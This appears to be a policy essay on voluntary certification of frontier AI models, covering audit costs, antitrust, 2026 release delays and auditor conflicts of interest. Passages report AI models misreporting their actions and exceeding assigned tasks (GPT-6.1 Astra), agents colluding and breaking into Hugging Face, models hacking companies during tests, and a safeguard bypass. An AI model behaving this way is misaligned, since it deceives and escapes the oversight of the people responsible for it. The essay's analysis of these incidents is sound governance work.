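Certification may favour incumbents partly because small developers would spend a larger share of their revenue on audits. A $10 million audit would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.1 percent of it, but would cost a start-up with $50 million in revenue 20 percent. Large developers will also have a strong influence on any standard because they know most about frontier models, and they may favour methods they already use. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who have knowledge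 the state needs but also bring their employers' interests.

Lawmakers can reduce the cost problem by exempting small companies. Connecticut's earlier bill counted a frontier developer as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept existing audits where practicable, so that companies don't pay twice for similar work. Ball proposes licensing several certifiers, so that companies aren't all bound by one rulebook that suits only the largest firms.

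An optional certificate should burden a start-up less than a licence, because the start-up can still sell its model uncertified. But this advantage shrinks as the incentive to certify grows. If uncertified developers face ruinous lawsuits and can't win government contracts, the certificate is optional in name only and creates much the same barrier as a licence. A weaker incentive would leave start-ups freer to refuse, but it wouldn't change many releases.

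### Whether voluntary schemes postpone law

A certificate could also give politicians an excuse to wait. They could point to the auditors and say the industry was dealing with the problem, and developers could ask for more time each year to let the scheme mature. The White House has already put off further action by leaving the Standards Authority's founders to settle standards first. A voluntary federal scheme would delay legislation even more effectively if Congress combined it with a ban on state rules.

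Compulsory audits need auditors, and few people know how to audit a frontier developer. A voluntary scheme could train more and show which standards are practical. California's designation process could do this for a later audit law. Voluntary schemes also don't always prevent legislation. Illinois passed its audit requirement while voluntary testing agreements with the federal government were already in place. But Illinois is only one state, and the requirement hasn't taken effect yet.

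Whether a certification scheme delays legislation probably depends on what it makes public. If certifiers publish how many developers refused an audit, failed one or released a model anyway, legislators will find it harder to claim that there is no problem. Neither of California's new laws requires such figures.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law limits what developers can agree to do together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Calder and Brandt agreed to hold back their new models until April, customers would wait longer for better products because two rivals had decided not to compete. The agreement might be illegal even if the companies meant well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on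 competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Companies can defend an agreed standard more easily than an agreed release date. Suppose two companies, Calder and Brandt, both promise not to release a model until an independent body has confirmed that its filters hold 99 times in 100. They still compete under this rule, because whichever passes first can launch while the other is fixing its filters. The standard becomes more suspect if they choose it because a new competitor can't meet it, or if the certifier delays that competitor's application. Aidan Gomez raised this danger when he accused the leading developers of forming a "cartel".

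Developers may also need to share information about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards. Ball warns that sharing it directly risks violating antitrust law, and says that a government or private governance body would have to act as an intermediary. Such a body could tell one developer that a particular attack defeats its filters without revealing a competitor's launch date.

A promise that one company makes on its own is safer still, because it involves no agreement. An offer to slow down if competitors do the same is riskier, because the FTC has brought cases over invitations to collude that nobody accepted. The FTC could therefore investigate Calder for promising jointly with Brandt to wait, even though it could also punish Calder for breaking such a promise.

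Congress could solve the problem by exempting specific safety agreements from antitrust law or by setting the waiting period itself. If a statute required every frontier developer to wait 30 days after submitting a model for testing, Calder and Brandt could comply without making any agreement with each other. Legal backing is therefore most necessary for the parts of a voluntary scheme that are most likely to delay a release.

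## What developers did when safety and release conflicted

Since 2023 the leading developers have retreated from several safety promises, roughly as would be expected if competition defeats voluntary checks and developers drop promises that would delay a launch. But they have also delayed, restricted and cancelled models at some commercial cost, which competition alone doesn't explain. Although none of these decisions depended on a certificate, they show when developers will bear the kind of cost a certificate could impose.

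### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included having staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, protecting the models' weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and can't do. The White House created no penalties for breaking these promises and no way to monitor the companies.

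In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered each question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the full team settled the rest. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the commitment, so a zero may mean that the company kept it but published no evidence of it.

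The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Meta scored 66.7 and Apple came last with 13.3.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, but only the lower one fits its other numbers. The 16 companies could each earn three points, one per question, for a total of 48. Eleven earned none and no company earned all three, so the other five earned at most 10 points, or 21 percent of the total. Some companies may have scored zero because they sensibly kept their defences secret, since publishing the details would help thieves. Secrecy can't explain the next lowest score, 34.4 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because such a reward works only if people know about it.

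All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. But only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety staff, partly by building safety assessments into their launch preparations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. These two promises relate most closely to release decisions, and 14 of the 16 companies scored zero on each. However, the promise about safety staff was so vague that Wang and colleagues found it hard to say what would count as keeping it.

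The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company that would have tested its models by attacking them anyway gets the same point as one that started because it had promised to. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Companies that signed in the first round also outscored those that signed in the second, and the researchers suspected that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

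At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that came much closer to a rule about releases. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the intolerable level. The signatories included xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, and Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Anthropic had published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

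The Seoul text commits companies to withholding a model that crosses a risk threshold, which is the strongest effect a safety check can have. But each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite its framework. Companies have since changed two of the best-known frameworks in ways that let them take competition into account.

### Exceptions for competitors

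Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level, it had to pause development and deployment.

Anthropic retreated early on from a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy still lacked the early-warning tests for the fourth level that the original promise had included. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text, and that its current policy did describe the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards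 it thought the model needed, but it had changed the promise before the promise could delay a launch, and it didn't mention the change in its main list of revisions.

Anthropic (2026) made a larger retreat on 24 February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

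Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with provisions for external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic kept it in version 3.4 in July. According to press accounts, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic wrote the first framework and gave competition as its reason for weakening it, which is good evidence for the competition argument. The weakened policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. If Anthropic judged a risk intolerable and had no lead over its competitors, the Seoul promise would require it to stop, but its own policy might not.

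OpenAI had added a narrower exception to its Preparedness Framework ten months earlier, in April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

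The clause has some logic. Suppose Calder's filters prevent ten serious attacks a year, and Brandt then releases an equally capable model with no filters. The ten attackers switch to Brandt's model, and all ten attacks happen whatever Calder does. Calder could then relax its filters without adding much harm, and customers whose legitimate requests the filters had blocked would benefit. But if Brandt's model is slightly weaker and only six of the attacks would succeed with it, Calder's filters still prevent the other four. The argument depends on how well Brandt's model can replace Calder's for attackers, and OpenAI's clause leaves that estimate to the company that would gain from relaxing its safeguards.

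An outside certifier could make it instead. Using fixed criteria would go further, because the certifier would not take Brandt into account at all. That would protect the four victims but make the certificate less attractive to Calder just when Brandt's release had put Calder under pressure.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month that it first had its Mythos-class models. For about four months, it let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them. It made the models generally available in June 2026, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking, as Amodei wrote in a post covered in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

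The public learned of the restriction on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave the partners access so that they could repair important software first. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that without the restriction, anyone with a credit card could have obtained ways to break into every major operating system and browser. He took Anthropic's word for this, partly because the company had demonstrated many of the flaws and won the cooperation of the largest technology and security firms, and because a bluff would have backfired quickly.

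Mythos is close to the hard case for market incentives, a model that serves its customers very well but endangers other people. Anthropic withheld it from most of its customers, though many would have wanted it. It scored 77.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 53.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

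The same article suggests a less noble reason, a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic had just stopped subscribers from using Claude through outside agent tools, and its chat service had been unavailable for 1.27 percent of the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours. A company that can't serve everybody loses less by limiting access, so the shortage probably made the decision easier. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose defenders of computer networks over its highest-paying customers, or why it linked general release to better safeguards.

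Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company against a critic, and nobody outside it has checked the claim. But no rival appears to have released a comparable model at once. Meta released Muse Spark a day after the Mythos announcement, but it ranked below models that OpenAI and Google were already selling. In October, according to Constantin, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners therefore had perhaps half a year to repair software before a rival's model came close.

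In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a long lead also allows the leader to be careful. The case of Mythos therefore refutes the claim that a commercial developer will always ship its best model, but not the narrower claim that developers are careful when their lead allows it. A limited release may also leak. An unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

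### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Days later, on 12 June, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the letter cited national security and demanded that Anthropic stop every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees.

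The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled the two models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which ones were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and that the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit the model's use for some hacking-related tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

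The government therefore played a decisive part, although according to Sexton another company had found the bypass. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, so the suspension lasted 19 days.

This is the only recent case in which an outsider's finding led to the withdrawal of a frontier model that its developer wanted to sell, and the withdrawal required the force of law. A voluntary certifier with the same finding could only have withdrawn its certificate, and Anthropic, which thought the problem was narrow, could have kept selling the model. But the case is a poor model for legal oversight. The government acted after the launch, published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, and gave Anthropic little chance to respond. If the flaw was narrow, customers went almost three weeks without a useful model for little benefit.

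### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar problem with a model's hacking abilities in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The company began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use the full capabilities.

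OpenAI thus kept most of the revenue while restricting the most dangerous function. This outcome combines two possible effects of a check, added safeguards for everybody and a limited release for one capability. Developers will probably prefer it whenever they can separate a danger from the rest of a product. The lost revenue is hard to estimate because security firms that would have paid for the full version may still get it later.

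The approach depends on the filters. If customers can bypass them, as somebody apparently did with Fable 5, the restricted version gives them the same access as the unrestricted one. OpenAI also chose the classification and safeguards itself, so the case shows that a developer will follow its own framework when doing so still allows it to launch.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Filters were less useful for GPT-6.1 Astra because the problem was the model's own behavior. OpenAI planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not release it. In some internal tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety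 systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points.

An OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI didn't say which two. Without knowing the tests and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard to a model it needed more urgently.

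OpenAI didn't need the cancelled model very urgently. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before. On the day of the cancellation, a spokesperson said more models would come soon (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*), and GPT-6.1 Sol followed. Customers had several close substitutes from OpenAI itself, so few of them had a reason to leave.

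Publicity may also have played a part. Since July, OpenAI had disclosed several incidents in which its models acted outside their instructions, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The week before, it had said it would temporarily halt the training of its top models on tasks involving external tools. Selling a model that was more likely to exceed its instructions would have been especially embarrassing after these disclosures. OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was also a day away, and people there would have asked about the model. The internal tests gave OpenAI its reason, but the recent incidents probably made ignoring them riskier.

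### Meta's delayed Muse model

Meta's delay of its Muse model is harder to assess, because the evidence that safety motivated it comes from Zuckerberg's own post. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta had disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test, after a configuration error gave it internet access. That incident may have contributed to the delay, or the delay may already have begun.

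Without an original launch date, outsiders cannot tell a safety delay from an ordinary one. Developers usually have several reasons to spend three more months on a model, and a chief executive can choose which to mention. The Muse case is therefore weak evidence of restraint, though Meta evidently saw some benefit in telling the public it had waited.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The model didn't exist yet, though some headlines described this as a delayed release. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give Anthropic time to protect its weights from theft and make its models behave more reliably. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory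 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic bears these costs whether or not its next launch ends up six weeks late. At the earlier estimate of $0.7 billion in lost revenue for a month's delay, a six-week delay would lose it about $1 billion more.

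Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that, in the same essay, Amodei also said Anthropic had postponed the general release of some finished models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company had limited its own use of one model while testing continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays", but he published no figure.

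Tech Trenches doubts that the training delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The products that brought in money that quarter came out on time, with Claude Opus 5.5 released in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

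The delay was probably real. Anthropic had mentioned it in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and before the share sale, when bad news could have lowered the price. The criticism about cost is stronger. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the essay appeared, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

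The decision also seems inconsistent with the reason for dropping the pledge to pause. In February, Anthropic thought it pointless to bind itself while rivals pressed ahead, yet in November it slowed down although no rival had promised to do the same. The most likely explanation is that a company will more readily accept a delay whose length it controls than a rule that could stop it for an unknown time. If so, developers will resist certificates with strict criteria even when they are willing to wait, because the certifier would decide how long the wait lasts.

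### Causes, costs and substitutes

The table lists the causes, costs and substitutes for each case in 2026. A substitute is a model that could have met most of the same customers' needs at about that time.

| Case | Effect on release | Main cause | Cost | Close substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, February to June | Limited release, then general release after about four months | Anthropic's own assessment; scarce computing may have helped | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | None at first; GLM-5.3 came close at hacking by October |
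| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Suspension after launch; Fable 5 returned after 19 days | Government order, after another company reported a bypass | Lost sales; no published figure | Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Restricted hacking functions | OpenAI's own risk classification | Unknown | The restricted version itself |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No release | OpenAI's internal tests, probably with some pressure from publicity | A launch planned for October | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and later GPT-6.1 Sol |
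| Meta's Muse | Delay of several months | Meta's own decision | Unknown | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Training starts at least six weeks late | Anthropic's own decision | Perhaps $1 billion if the launch slips equally | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Other new Anthropic models, November | General release postponed with no fixed date | Anthropic judged its misuse safeguards too weak | "Costly delays", with no figure | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

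In six of the seven cases the developer made the decision itself, and no published account credits an outside assessor with changing the developer's mind. Outsiders may still have had some influence, because developers prepare for tests and respond to criticism in private. But a certificate would have to work when a developer wants to release a model and a voluntary assessor objects, and there is no known case in which the developer then gave way.

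A developer with other new models on sale has fewer sales at stake (*dV* in the payoff condition) when it withholds one. Cases of this kind show that a developer will give up a small advantage for safety, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if its only competitive model failed a test. The Mythos case is the best evidence that a developer will make a larger sacrifice, but Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time.

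The causes partly support each of the three positions. Competition weakened the written promises, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the market argument. Mythos fits neither very well, so Anthropic's concern for its reputation or for people who were not its customers must explain part of the decision. Only the government overruled a developer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also takes a mixed view of Anthropic. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't do the right thing, and sometimes has no real choice.

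### Cases that nobody disclosed

These cases are not a fair sample, because developers usually decide which ones the public hears about. Suppose that 20 models fail their developers' own safety tests in a year. The developers release 12 without mentioning the failures, quietly drop five, and announce that they are withholding three. The public knows of only three failed models, all of them held back, when developers actually held back eight of the 20. If the developers had instead released two, quietly dropped 15, and announced the same three, the public record would be identical, but they would have held back 18 of the 20.

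Unreported cases could make developers look more or less careful than they are. A company may hide a cancelled model to avoid revealing its plans to rivals or worrying investors. It has a stronger reason to hide a release that went ahead despite bad results, since disclosure could bring lawsuits and new laws. Announcing a delay, by contrast, can improve its reputation. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate developers' restraint, though nobody can say by how much.

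Developers don't always disclose even serious events promptly. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, but Google didn't report this until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. A failed test that harmed nobody would be much easier to keep secret.

An auditor with access to a developer's test records could count every model that failed, including those that customers never heard of, and compare that count with what the developer released. If the developer let the auditor publish the count, it would show more about voluntary restraint than announced delays do.

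## Whether an auditor chosen and paid by the developer can say no

An auditor that counted Calder's failed models would need Calder's permission to publish the count. Calder would probably also have chosen the auditor, paid its fee and decided which records it could see. The White House Accord leaves all of these decisions to the developer. A certificate from such an auditor can restrain a release only if the auditor is sometimes willing to refuse its client.

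### What a refusal costs the auditor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Calder pays an auditor $10 million a year and that the auditor hopes to keep the contract for five more years. The auditor finds that Calder-4 falls slightly short of the standard. If it refuses the certificate, the chance that Calder replaces it rises by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $20 million in fees. If it passes the model, its expected loss is only $10 million, because there is a 5 percent chance that an accident exposes the bad decision and costs it $200 million in other business.

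This can happen without bribery or lying, because audits involve many small judgments, such as whether a partly successful attack counts as a failure of the filters. Staff who know what a refusal would cost may settle most of these judgments in Calder's favour.

Calder has other ways to apply pressure. It can sound out several auditors and hire the most lenient, give the auditor too little time to find much, or reserve the right to remove findings from the report. It can also offer the auditor's staff jobs. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit rating analysts who left to work for companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before they moved, but did not do so for other companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that some AI assessors come from the developers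 and may still own shares that they can't yet sell.

### Why one certifier may reveal little

A single certifier for the whole industry would keep developers from exploiting their choice of auditor, but Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) why it may still disappoint. In his model, sellers know the quality of their products but buyers don't. One certifier, which can measure quality perfectly and aims only to earn as much as possible, announces in advance what it will charge and how much of the result it will publish.

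Of the three models in the disclosure example, Ashby's is worth 90 to customers, Calder's 70 and Brandt's 20. Customers assume that any model without a certificate is the worst one. If the certifier publishes exact values, its best fee is 50. Ashby and Calder pay it, Brandt doesn't, and the certifier earns 100. If it instead gives all three developers the same certificate, which reveals nothing about how the models differ, customers pay the average of 60 for each model. The certifier can then charge each developer 40 and earn 120, because each is left with 20, the price of an uncertified model.

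A fourth model might fail so often that it would cost customers 20 more than it is worth. Customers then won't buy any uncertified model, since it might be this one. If the certifier passed all four, their average value would be 40 and it would earn 160. By rejecting the fourth, it can charge the other three 60 each and earn 180. So the certifier sets a minimum standard but reveals nothing about how the models that meet it differ. The standard is set at the point where customers would stop buying, which may be far too low for a model that mainly endangers people other than its customers.

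Competition can change this. Suppose a second certifier offers to publish exact values for a fee of 5. Ashby would keep 85 instead of nothing, so it switches. The vague certificate then covers only models worth 70 and 20, and Calder leaves too. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because the safest seller always has a reason to pay for a more informative certificate.

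This result depends on certifiers sticking to their rules and on buyers seeing what the certifiers find. Developers can undermine both conditions by shopping for ratings. Suppose Calder's filters actually hold 97 times in 100 and the standard requires 99. Each auditor is honest but imprecise, and is equally likely to measure 95, 97 or 99. With one auditor, Calder has a one-in-three chance of passing. If it privately commissions three audits and publishes only the best, its chance rises to 70 percent.

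In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that shopping for ratings inflates the published ones even when every rater is unbiased, and that it does more damage for complex products, on which honest raters disagree more. Frontier models are surely among these. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro found in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012) that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, because issuers can shop between them for the better rating. Competition between auditors therefore helps a careful developer prove that its model is safe, but unless customers learn about every audit a developer commissioned, it also helps a careless one hide that its model is unsafe.

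### What happened when borrowers paid for their ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's didn't do so for corporate bonds until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

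The increase was confined to bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. A general improvement in the economy or a new rating method would not easily explain that pattern. However, the evidence comes from only one agency's switch, half a century ago.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the arrival of Fitch as a serious third competitor in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. This is the opposite of what Lizzeri's model suggests we could hope for, and it fits the theory of ratings shopping.

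Reputation did restrain the agencies in some markets. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) looked for signs that agencies delayed downgrades to please companies that issued bonds, and concluded that concern for reputation mattered more. But in the market for mortgage-backed securities, a few large issuers brought the agencies much of their business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), by Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan, showed that securities from large issuers in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 later lost more value than similarly rated ones from small issuers. Investors had demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities from the start, apparently because they suspected that the ratings were too generous.

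A rating agency with a thousand corporate borrowers as clients can annoy one of them without losing much income. Annoying a client is riskier when a few clients supply much of the agency's income, and an auditor of frontier AI developers is closer to that position.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Ratings data can't fully separate the effect of payment from other differences between agencies and periods. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

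Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and often paid it less than proper measurements would have cost. The state approved auditors and limited how many consecutive years one could audit the same plant.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new arrangement that lasted two years. It changed several things at once:

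- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover honest work.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. These auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

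Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both the old and new rules during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. Their competence and character were the same in both cases, so the incentives must explain the difference.

The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a fifth of the typical spread between plants), with most of the drop at the dirtiest ones. They did so partly because the regulator could punish or close a plant that its auditor reported. Calder-4's developer would not face the same threat from an honest audit.

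The experiment tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much random assignment or the repeat measurements would have achieved alone. It does show that approving and rotating auditors was not enough, since Gujarat did both before the experiment.

### A market with few clients and few auditors

The conflict of interest is probably worse in frontier AI than in Gujarat. An auditor who offended one factory owner there could look for work at hundreds of other plants, but an auditor of frontier models has perhaps five possible clients, and losing one might cost it a fifth of its income.

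Assigning auditors at random is also harder in AI. Andrew Freedman of Fathom estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and each covers only some dangers. If three of them can test how much a model helps with biological weapons, and two already have ties to Calder, only one is eligible for the draw. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

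Repeat measurements would need Calder's cooperation too. An engineer can return to a factory chimney and take another sample, but a second team can rerun a test on Calder-4 only if Calder provides the same version of the model with the same safeguards removed. Even then, the two teams may disagree about what the result means, because they have no legal limit to compare it with, as auditors in Gujarat had for each pollutant.

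One advantage of a small market is that thousands of outsiders examine every frontier release within days, so people would quickly notice if an auditor had passed a model with obvious flaws. Concern for reputation would therefore constrain the auditor more than it constrained auditors in Gujarat, but only for flaws that become public soon after release.

### Evaluators that charge nothing

Several leading evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by not charging developers. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to a forum post by METR's founder, elizabethbarnes, it was previously open to donations from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, if those donations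 made up less than half of its funding.

METR followed this policy when it reviewed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

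Free access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. METR can't study an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this dependence and the free computing it receives give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

In the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The motive was public-spirited, since a report so harsh that no developer ever admitted an investigator again would do little good. But the worry still creates pressure to write a milder report, as a fee would.

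It evidently didn't prevent METR from publishing embarrassing findings, including that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in their drafts. This is evidence that an evaluator that charges no fee can criticise its host, but it is weaker evidence about certification, because nobody had asked METR whether OpenAI should be allowed to release a model.

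Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded evaluation partnership. Another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release, NPR found. Accenture is much larger than METR and could more easily survive losing an evaluation contract, but a quarrel could also put its other work with Anthropic at risk. Koivula and Tlaie warn of this kind of conflict, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from consulting for Enron while it audited Enron's books.

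### What the contracts allow evaluators to publish

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR (2026) therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

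OpenAI has since put more of these terms in writing. In November it agreed to host staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its contract in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve each member of the team. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information.

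The contract also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which includes every model before its launch. If an assessor with this contract found a serious problem in such a model, it could warn OpenAI's executives and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Customers would learn about the problem only after a release, if at all.

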